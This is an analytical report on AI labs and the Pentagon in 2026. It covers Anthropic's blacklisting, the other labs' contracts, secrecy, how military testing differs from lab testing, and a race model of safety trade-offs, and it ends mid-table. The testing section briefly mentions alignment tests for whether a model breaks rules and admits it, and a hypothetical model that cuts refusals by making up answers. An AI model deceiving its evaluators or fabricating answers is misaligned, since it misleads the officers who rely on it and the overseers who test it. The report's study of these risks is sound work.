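The military reportedly struggled at first to remove Claude, but it had nearly finished the switch in about six months. Michael concluded that the Pentagon had erred by relying on a single model. It now has several suppliers, so it can replace any one of them more easily, and each has less power to insist on a safety limit.

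### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and the courts enforce them, so a company that adds its own limits is claiming a share in decisions that nobody elected it to make. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. One can accept the main argument without believing that Anthropic was disloyal.

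Another, more practical argument is that commanders have to know their equipment will work, and they can't stop to discuss a contract during an attack. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer could reasonably see the call as another step that could fail.

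Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. The appeals court called the possibility of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation "deeply sobering".

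Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else but weaker reasons to blacklist a company, since Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The democratic argument also depends on the law keeping up with the technology. US agencies can already buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. Using an AI model to combine these records for millions of people might be legal, even though Congress never decided to allow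 it.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI says it kept some limits by negotiating restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons in the agreement it announced hours after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the hasty deal had made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides renegotiated some of the restrictions. According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the restrictions still leave room for interpretation. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place.

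OpenAI's limits probably stay close to existing law, because Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract and had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits beyond the law. If the Pentagon followed that order, OpenAI's contract could include a clause against illegal surveillance, which only repeats the law, but probably not one against analyzing legally purchased location records. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have given OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic, which would fit Lin's finding that officials objected most to Anthropic's public criticism.

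Less is known about Google and xAI. Both signed agreements for classified networks, but by September the government had not given The Intercept the contracts. Hegseth's order applied to these labs too, and he told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Google and xAI most likely accepted "any lawful use", perhaps with wording that outsiders haven't seen.

### Could Anthropic refuse because it didn't need the money?

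Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while its sales were about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and growing fast. The company may have kept its limits because it could afford to lose the agreement.

But Anthropic stood to lose far more than the agreement. By the time it refused, Hegseth had already threatened to cut it off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Anthropic later told Lin's court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients linked to the Pentagon. Rao, its finance chief, feared losing multiple billions of dollars in 2026. If that meant $3 billion, the loss would have been about 16% of a year's sales at the first-quarter rate. Anthropic may have expected the courts to step in. Lin suspended most of the measures in March, so nobody knows what they would have cost in full.

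The other labs' choices also count against a purely financial explanation. OpenAI and Google stayed on as suppliers even though their military income was tiny compared with their other sales, so having little Pentagon income to lose isn't enough to make a lab refuse. xAI, which had weak sales, stayed too. That fits the idea that poorer labs accept the Pentagon's terms, but xAI had no known objection to them and had just become part of SpaceX, a large military contractor.

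Anthropic said it refused on principle, because dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its caution was also a selling point, and some customers and employees had chosen the company for it. We can't separate these motives from one dispute, because Anthropic had both strong finances and strong convictions. Better evidence would come from a lab with similar convictions and little cash, or from Anthropic if it faced the same demand during a slump.

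For a lab short of money, the threat a designation posed to its other business could matter more than Pentagon revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, regardless of who wins in court. In a downturn, lost customers would be harder to replace and investors harder to reassure. A lab might therefore give up a safety limit to avoid a designation, even if it earned almost nothing from the military.

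The September ruling strengthens this threat because the Pentagon no longer has to show that a supplier means harm. OpenAI may be the first leading lab to face it while sales are stalled, since its 2025 agreement expires in June 2027. If OpenAI then dropped its remaining restrictions while Google, which has a much richer parent, kept similar ones under the same pressure, money would be a more convincing explanation for OpenAI's decision.

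## Secrecy: evidence from patents, company disclosure and classified work

If OpenAI dropped its remaining restrictions, the public might not find out for a long time. The Intercept had to sue to get details of the labs' July 2025 agreements, and it published them fourteen months after the labs signed. Defense work could make AI labs more secretive, but labs also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to the military.

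### Three kinds of secrecy

Classification is secrecy required by law. An official decides that releasing information would damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Only people with the right clearance who need the information for their work may see it, and leaking it can be a crime. Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A lab's commercial model doesn't become classified when the Army buys it, but the Army's prompts, the model's answers and the results of tests on secret data can be.

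Commercial confidentiality covers information a lab keeps from its competitors, such as its training methods or prices. The lab chooses which employees to tell, and it can later publish the information. It has less freedom with a customer's secrets, which a nondisclosure agreement usually protects.

A customer may also not want to be discussed. Some Pentagon contracts require the contractor to get written approval before releasing even unclassified information about the work. Even without such a clause, a lab that hopes for another contract may keep quiet, though its staff can usually discuss the work among themselves. Companies often leave private customers unnamed too. *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* cites earlier research that found companies left out the names of 28% of their major customers between 1976 and 2006.

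Suppose an imaginary lab, Tern, finds its supply-planning model sending trucks over a bridge that no longer exists. If this happens on the classified network, Tern's cleared engineers can fix the mistake there, but they may not be able to describe it to the uncleared colleagues who test Tern's other models. Tern also can't mention it in its system card, the public report on how it tested a model. If the engineers can reproduce the mistake on made-up data, they can probably discuss it inside the company. Tern might still leave it out of the system card to avoid helping a rival or annoying the Army.

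Classification is therefore the only one of the three that could routinely keep a lab's own safety researchers from learning how its model fails.

### Patents the government kept secret

The best measurements of how government secrecy affects companies come from the Second World War. In July 1940, Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defense. The office stopped processing the patent application, and the inventor could not appeal. Anyone who disclosed the invention risked losing the patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison.

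*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. The office used them most heavily in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, it lifted nearly all of them, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, used government archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications. To see how the orders affected companies, he measured how each firm's patenting changed from before the war to after it, then compared firms that had larger and smaller shares of their wartime applications made secret. The main comparison included only firms that had received at least one order, so that firms doing militarily sensitive work weren't compared with firms in unrelated industries.

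The table shows the percentage-point change in a firm's chance of filing any patent in a field if all of its wartime applications in that field became secret, compared with almost none.

| Firms | 1946–1950 | 1951–1955 | 1956–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without a wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With a wartime research contract | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |

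None of the estimates for firms with research contracts is clearly different from zero. The harm fell on firms without a government customer, and was greatest for small firms. A contractor could still sell a secret invention to the government and ask permission to share it with other military suppliers, while a firm without a contract could neither patent its invention nor sell it openly.

Patent counts can't show whether these firms invented less or stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they cut back on research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more among large firms.

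Gross also studied whether secrecy slowed later inventors who might have built on the hidden work. He used the fact that the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He measured how each year's secret patents performed compared with other patents from the same class and year. Simply comparing all secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials picked the important inventions, which other inventors would cite more anyway.

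Among firms without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited at least once. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a few years, since the gap appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross found no such effect for contractors' patents. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so he also tracked new technical words in patent titles and got similar results.

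Secrecy also kept products off the market. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogs, compared with about 10% of the terms from other patents.

These results suggest that secrecy poses more risk to the companies around AI labs than to the labs themselves. If officials restricted a field of AI research, a lab with a Pentagon contract could keep working under the restrictions, while start-ups and universities might abandon the field. Gross points out that large companies might even benefit, because secrecy also holds back their competitors.

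But the wartime orders were compulsory and unrelated to a firm's need for money, whereas a lab that turned to defense in a slump would accept secrecy in exchange for income. The government also uses secrecy orders far less now. Under a 1951 law that allows appeals and yearly reviews, the patent office issued 1,171 of them from 2005 to 2015, or about one for every 5,000 applications. AI researchers spread their ideas mainly through papers and software, and a secrecy order on a patent application covers those only if they describe the same invention.

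### What contractors tell investors

Selling to the government seems to make companies more open about their finances. Samuels (2020), in *Government Procurement and Changes in Firm Transparency*, argues that this happens because officials insist on good internal records. A company that has to show what each project cost can also give its shareholders better information.

In a 2018 draft of the study, Samuels matched federal contracts from 2000 to 2016 with the accounts of US listed companies. Firms with the largest contracts relative to their sales were about 11% more likely to publish forecasts than firms with no contracts, and they announced their yearly results about two and a half days sooner. Companies that had just begun selling to the government also started issuing more forecasts than similar firms that hadn't.

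Companies like to publicize good news such as winning a contract, which could explain some of this. Samuels therefore looked at a rule change. In 1970 Congress set up a board to write uniform cost-accounting standards for defense contractors, over the contractors' opposition. The number of days a year on which the largest contractors' share prices didn't move then fell by about five, relative to other firms in their industries. A price that rarely moves can mean that investors have little information to trade on, though this is a rough measure of openness.

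The effect was stronger when the government demanded detailed cost data, and weaker when it bought ordinary commercial products. The labs' 2025 agreements adapt commercial models and are exempt from many of the usual accounting rules, so they will probably do little to make the labs more open with investors unless they lead to standard contracts. Anthropic became much more open about its finances in 2026, but that was because it sold shares to the public.

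Companies also worry about how much a government contract will reveal. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, including those supplied by contractors. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold a company's confidential information by dropping the requirement to show that releasing it would cause "substantial competitive harm" (Inside Government Contracts, *Supreme Court Shakes Up FOIA Exemption for Confidential Information*, 2019). He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Proprietary Information Cost of Contracting with the Government*, found that firms became more willing to bid for government contracts after the ruling. Some of the secrecy around government contracts therefore exists because suppliers want it.

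### Open accounts, closed technology

A company can tell investors more about its finances while telling the public less about its products. Shareholders want to know a contract's revenue and profit, which the company can often report without saying what it is building. Government Executive's *As Secret Pentagon Spending Rises, Defense Firms Cash in* (2019) describes defense executives telling Wall Street analysts that their "restricted" work was growing, without describing the projects. Classified spending made up about $76 billion, or almost 11%, of the Pentagon's budget request that year.

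An AI lab could do the same. Investors might learn from its accounts that military sales had doubled, while outside safety researchers would know less because its system card left out everything the lab had learned from military use.

Classification can also hide financial trouble. Many listed contractors warn shareholders that they can't fully describe their classified work, according to Washington Technology's *Rise of classified revenues creates transparency challenge* (2017). In July 2025, Lockheed reported $1.6 billion in new losses, including $950 million on a classified aircraft program with design and testing problems. Its profits plunged, its shares fell 10.8%, and shareholders sued, claiming it had played down the risk. A post on The D&O Diary, a blog on executives' legal liability, describes the case as a warning to companies that run classified programs.

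### What the government has released about AI

People outside the labs and the government can read the 2025 agreements mainly because The Intercept sued under FOIA, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Officials released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle reports that by September 2026 they had released a contract for putting OpenAI's models on classified networks, but not the other labs' equivalents. Biddle also shows that they redacted much of a separate document containing the disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause, which makes it harder to judge what the clause would have required.

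A redaction doesn't always show who wanted the information withheld. Agencies often let a contractor review records before releasing them. *Should Contractor FOIA Objections Be Labeled*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes a report from which the Pentagon's inspector general removed information because the contractor, Alenia North America, had objected. POGO wants agencies to label such redactions. With labels, readers of the AI contracts could tell whether the Pentagon or the lab wanted each redaction.

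FOIA also applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't require a lab to release its own emails about a contract or anything it learned while working on one.

The government has revealed even less about its voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, which it finished around August 1, 2026. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework that month and sued four government offices on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

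Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an October 30 letter in which the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Seven pages are the framework, which the government withheld partly because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Another seven are a draft executive order. The other 46 are messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. For those, the government claimed both national security and commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn the partners' names from the labs' customer lists.

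The framework covers models that labs intend to release commercially, so a lab with no military customers could take part and face the same restrictions. This secrecy is therefore not evidence that defense contracts make labs secretive, but it does show that national security officials can limit what the public learns about a commercial model without buying anything. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) mentions reports that the government's own AI testing center had orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

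### The case for secrecy

Some of this information could do harm. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the lab's safeguards. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same. A thief might even use the list of trusted partners to choose which companies to attack for early access to a powerful model.

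Secrecy can also keep inventions hidden. Gross tracked new technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Their use in books and other patents jumped only in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended, which suggests that the inventions had stayed largely hidden during the war. AI may be harder to hide because several labs often develop similar methods at about the same time.

The case for hiding the rules is weaker. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the tests used on models, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." A lab could similarly withhold its weights and the details of an attack but publish which risks it tested for and whether the model passed.

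Labs were also becoming more secretive before they had much military work. In March 2023, ten months before it dropped its ban on military uses, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, training data or training methods, citing both competition and safety. Commercial rivalry had already ended much of the openness that a defense contract might have threatened.

### How to isolate the military effect

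A downturn would make the military's influence on a lab's secrecy harder to detect. A lab might guard its methods more closely if sales fell and rivals cut their prices, whether or not it worked for the Pentagon. It might also tell investors more to win them back if funding fell. If a lab signed a defense contract during a slump and then published less, the cause could be the contract or commercial pressure.

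The labs' different paths in 2026 allow a rough test of whether classified work makes labs more secretive. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, while OpenAI and Google agreed to put their models on classified networks. Researchers could count each lab's safety papers and the test results in its system cards before and after these changes. If classified work increases secrecy, OpenAI and Google should have become less open relative to Anthropic. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which could affect how much it disclosed, and three companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

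Comparing researchers within one lab would be more convincing, because they share the same finances and competitors. The comparison would test whether those who joined military projects publish less than colleagues who had worked on similar subjects but stayed on commercial projects. It would need to include earlier publication records, because the lab may have chosen people who already published little.

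The most direct evidence would be a log of every paper or system card that a lab delayed or cut, with the date and whether the reason was classification, the lab's own commercial interests or a customer's request. A lab could publish yearly totals for each reason without revealing any secrets. If the military totals rose after the lab signed a defense contract while the commercial totals stayed flat, the contract would be the likely cause.

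## Testing: how military and public evaluation of AI differ

Labs test mainly for what could go wrong when the public uses a model, while the Pentagon tests whether a system can do a particular military job. An Army officer could therefore learn little from even a complete system card about whether a model is fit to help plan an attack. A lab that turned to military customers would face different tests, which could be stricter or looser than its own.

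### Testing for public release

A lab usually starts by testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Its researchers often switch off some safeguards for these tests to see what the model could do if someone else removed them.

Labs also test for misuse by sending the model harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past its training, and counting how many it answers. They call this red-teaming and use the results to strengthen the safeguards. Alignment tests cover what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, researchers might give the model a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, then check whether it breaks the rule and whether it admits doing so.

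Outside testers, such as government institutes and nonprofit groups, may also test the model before its release. The lab then decides whether to release it and describes the tests in a system card. For most of these tests, the lab chooses the method and sets the pass mark.

### Testing for military use

Pentagon officials first write a requirement that sets out what a system must do, for whom and in what conditions. Developmental tests then check whether the system meets its specifications while engineers can still change it. In operational tests, ordinary military users try it in conditions as close as possible to real ones. A translation tool that works well in a laboratory could fail these tests because the radio link is slow or tired soldiers misread the screen. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not match how well it performs in operation, and recommends that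 program offices, testers and operators keep revising the measures together.

The Pentagon has written rules and advice specifically for testing AI. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental tests of systems that act with little or no human involvement. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, manuals set out what a program must do and guidebooks explain how to do it.

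A new weapon also needs a legal review, in which military lawyers decide whether it complies with the laws of war. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials under the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09*. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This senior review may be rare. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it, so either none had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or officials had granted waivers. That statement is too old to show how often the review happens now.

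On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid revision could put troops and allies at risk, and asked what the Pentagon would do if it shortened tests (Gallego (2026)). But other parts of the memorandum could make tests stricter. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it also calls for standard testing methods for high-security AI systems.

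| What testers check | Lab, before public release | Pentagon, before military use |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making weapons or hacking | A main concern | May be a skill the buyer wants |
| Deception and rule-breaking by the model | Alignment tests | Mostly where it affects the mission |
| Performance on classified data | Usually not possible | Yes, with cleared testers |
| Use by hurried or tired staff | Little | Operational tests |
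| Lawfulness as a weapon | No | Yes, if it counts as a weapon |
| Who sees the results | The public, through the system card | Mostly officials and the contractor |

### A model that summarizes intelligence

Suppose a lab called Tern adapts its model to summarize intelligence for officers who choose targets. The model reads drone reports, intercepted messages and informants' accounts of a building, then writes a paragraph about who uses it.

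Before the public release, Tern's testers asked the model how to build a roadside bomb and counted an answer as a failure. Army testers give the model an intercepted message in which an insurgent explains how to build one and count a refusal as a failure. Tern's safety team can therefore see a lower refusal rate as a bad result while the Army sees it as a good one.

But a model can also decline to answer because the reports don't contain enough information. If Tern trains it to answer almost everything, it may guess who is in the building. Army testers would need to count unsupported answers as well as refusals, because a model could achieve a very low refusal rate by making things up.

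Both Tern and the Army care about errors, but an operational test can also show whether people catch them. In an invented example, the model gets an important fact wrong in 2% of its summaries. Analysts who compare each summary with the original reports catch 90% of those mistakes, so 2 in every 1,000 summaries reach a commander with a mistake.

Tern then cuts the model's error rate to 1%. The analysts rarely see it go wrong, so they check less carefully and catch only 30% of the mistakes. As a result, 7 in every 1,000 summaries reach a commander with a mistake. The model makes half as many mistakes as before, but commanders get more than three times as many bad summaries. Tern would report the lower error rate in its system card, and only a test with real analysts that lasts long enough for them to get used to the model would reveal the problem.

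The senior review under Directive 3000.09 probably wouldn't apply to Tern's model, because an officer chooses the target and a different system attacks it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Even this broader definition might leave out a model that only writes summaries, even though a commander might order an attack based on one.

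### Fewer testers

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests to shrink to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops.

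GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The office also removed many programs from its oversight list, which fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even with the shorter list, it had almost four programs for each civilian position in January, compared with about three before the cuts.

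The office also lost outside help. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research center, received notice that all its work for the office was ending, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. GAO found that a stoppage on the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

GAO concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had received more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also feared that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings, and that the armed services might use a faster buying process to avoid some tests.

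The cuts are poor evidence about the effects of a downturn, since Hegseth ordered them while the labs' sales were booming. But they affect the testing a lab would face if it turned to defense now. The main worry is AI built into weapons, because the office oversees weapon programs rather than office software.

Hegseth defended taking more risks when buying technology in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This can be sensible, because troops who wait years for a perfect system have to fight with an old one. Elke Schwarz, a London professor who studies military AI, replies that "move fast and break things" is no motto for a conscientious military. Hegseth's approach works only if the new systems make operations safer, and he cut the office that would help him determine whether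 they do.

### What is known about the models on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon announced GenAI.mil in December 2025 as a platform for more than three million troops, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first AI tool on it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

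According to the announcements, all three had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for storing and processing sensitive unclassified data. Meeting this data security standard makes the platform safer for sensitive documents, but the standard doesn't measure how often a model misreads them or whether its users notice. The Pentagon may have tested for both, but most of what officials have said publicly about the models' quality is users' impressions, such as Michael's comment that Grok was faster than its rivals.

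ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified paperwork like planning, policy and logistics documents, where most mistakes are easy to fix. But habits formed on paperwork could carry over to more dangerous work. One official told Vincent in September that staff couldn't submit finished work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Making people learn a new skill is reasonable, but staff who must use a model also need to know when to distrust it.

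The stakes are higher on classified networks, where the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models within months. Even a new model that is better on average makes different mistakes, so a test of Claude can't show where ChatGPT or Grok will fail. Little is publicly known about how thoroughly the Pentagon tested the replacements. Michael's plan to keep several models and switch between them as the technology changes would require frequent retesting.

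### Government tests before public release

In 2026 the government also took a larger role in testing models before their public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements with major labs to do this testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the tests focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make such testing compulsory but could build a voluntary system on CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency.

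President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary system but put national security agencies in charge. Agencies develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Labs can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, though Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's work.

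The order rules out any compulsory license. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the system became voluntary in name only. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then got approval for a broad launch in July. The think tank also warns that a president could favor friendly companies or secretly demand changes to models' outputs, but these are predictions. Outsiders can't easily check for such abuses because the administration has refused to publish the framework.

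These tests have a different purpose from military ones. A model that is very good at breaking into networks poses a risk if the public gets it, but a military cyber unit might want to buy it for that ability. The NSA's assessment also wouldn't show whether the same model can summarize an intelligence report accurately.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding independent assessors from research centers that work for the government, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on the labs for money. The 2025 cuts to the institute's work suggest that such assessors would be independent of the labs but not of the Pentagon.

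### Would defense work make testing stricter?

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal is part of a broader case for involving the military in testing. Testers with security clearances know about enemy weapons and real attacks that a lab's staff may never hear of, and they can try a model on secret data without risking a leak. The Pentagon has also long tested equipment that can kill people if it fails. On this view, a lab that took on military customers would have to meet higher standards than it sets for itself.

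Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) take the opposite view in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They agree that traditional military standards are strict, but argue that AI labs have replaced them with weaker ones under the same names. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind instead used the term for something that helps set a target for a model's safeguards.

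Their main objection is that nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in general. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft because they have no single test for every vehicle. Similarly, a good score on puzzles or general knowledge doesn't show that a model can safely help choose targets.

Khlaaf and Myers West also want numerical limits on risk, set through democratic debate rather than by the companies selling the technology. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target of 0.1. Engineers also use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety system may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and the highest at most 0.01%. Tern's improved model, with a 1% error rate, would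 barely get past the lowest level, though the comparison is loose because a bad summary isn't always dangerous.

It is harder to decide whether to compare AI with people. An analyst who summarizes reports by hand also makes mistakes, so a model is arguably good enough if it makes fewer. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. One model could also make the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, while analysts working separately tend to make different ones. But the Pentagon can't sensibly ignore human performance, because analysts will write the summaries if it rejects the model.

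Their criticism is convincing when a lab or the Pentagon uses a general test as evidence that a model is ready for a military task. It is weaker against the labs' tests for public release, because someone has to check whether a user could design a biological weapon with an AI model, a risk that aircraft regulators don't have to consider.

Both sides therefore think well of traditional military testing, but they disagree mainly about whether the Pentagon will apply it to AI. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group created to work out how to evaluate AI models for defense. It relied on general capability tests, and the Pentagon followed it with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They wrote before GenAI.mil existed, so their evidence comes from early trials. The manual and guidebook on testing AI suggest that stricter rules are available, but the cuts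 to the test office make them harder to enforce.

Even a strict test helps only if someone can act on the result. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says that NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If Tern's tests showed that its model was too unreliable for choosing targets, Tern could warn the Army but might lose the contract if it tried to forbid that use.

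A lab short of money would have the most to lose by raising such a problem. It would also want an easy test, because under a prototype agreement like Tern's the Pentagon pays only after accepting each step. The lab can negotiate those agreements, so any pressure for easier tests should show up in the acceptance criteria. If labs with falling sales or funding negotiated lower accuracy targets or shorter trials than richer labs doing similar work, that would be the first direct evidence that a downturn weakens military testing.

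## International competition: race models and evidence from the US and China

A lab that accepts an easier test to win a contract is giving up safety for income, and labs and countries that fear losing a race may also give up safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically when rivals would do this. The model doesn't include customers or investors, but a turn to military work could change several of the quantities it includes.

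### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

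Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.28 (0.7 × 0.4), so the follower would reduce its safety and win.

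To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety until the follower gains nothing by overtaking it, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.5. The follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, and it can get the same value by letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
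|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The teams grow more hostile | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| The leader loses half its lead | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The follower falls further behind | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Both lose the same amount of capability | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |

In this model, a downturn that set both teams back equally would not change the risk of disaster, but one that set back only the leader would increase it.

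### What military customers might change

Military work by AI labs could increase enmity between the US and China. If American labs' models help the Pentagon plan attacks, Chinese officials have more reason to fear an American lead, and the same is true of American officials if Chinese labs do similar work. But much of that fear already exists, so a few more contracts might not add much to it. Chatham House notes that many policymakers in Washington regard virtually all Chinese technology as potentially military, because Beijing can call on any company to help.

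A commercial downturn could also change the number of teams in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, there are n teams, and each team's capability is drawn at random from a range with a maximum of μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With μ at 1 and e at 0.8, the chance of disaster is 37.5% with two teams and 58% with three.

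A downturn that closed weak labs would therefore make the race safer, and defense contracts that kept them open would partly reverse that effect. Chatham House expects military spending to also bring in new competitors, particularly in Europe, where by some estimates venture investment in dual-use AI grew about 80% between 2024 and 2025. But most of these companies make drones or specialized software. They add to the number of teams in the race only if they try to build the most advanced general-purpose models.

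The effect of secrecy is harder to predict. The chance of disaster below is calculated from the model's formulas for two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
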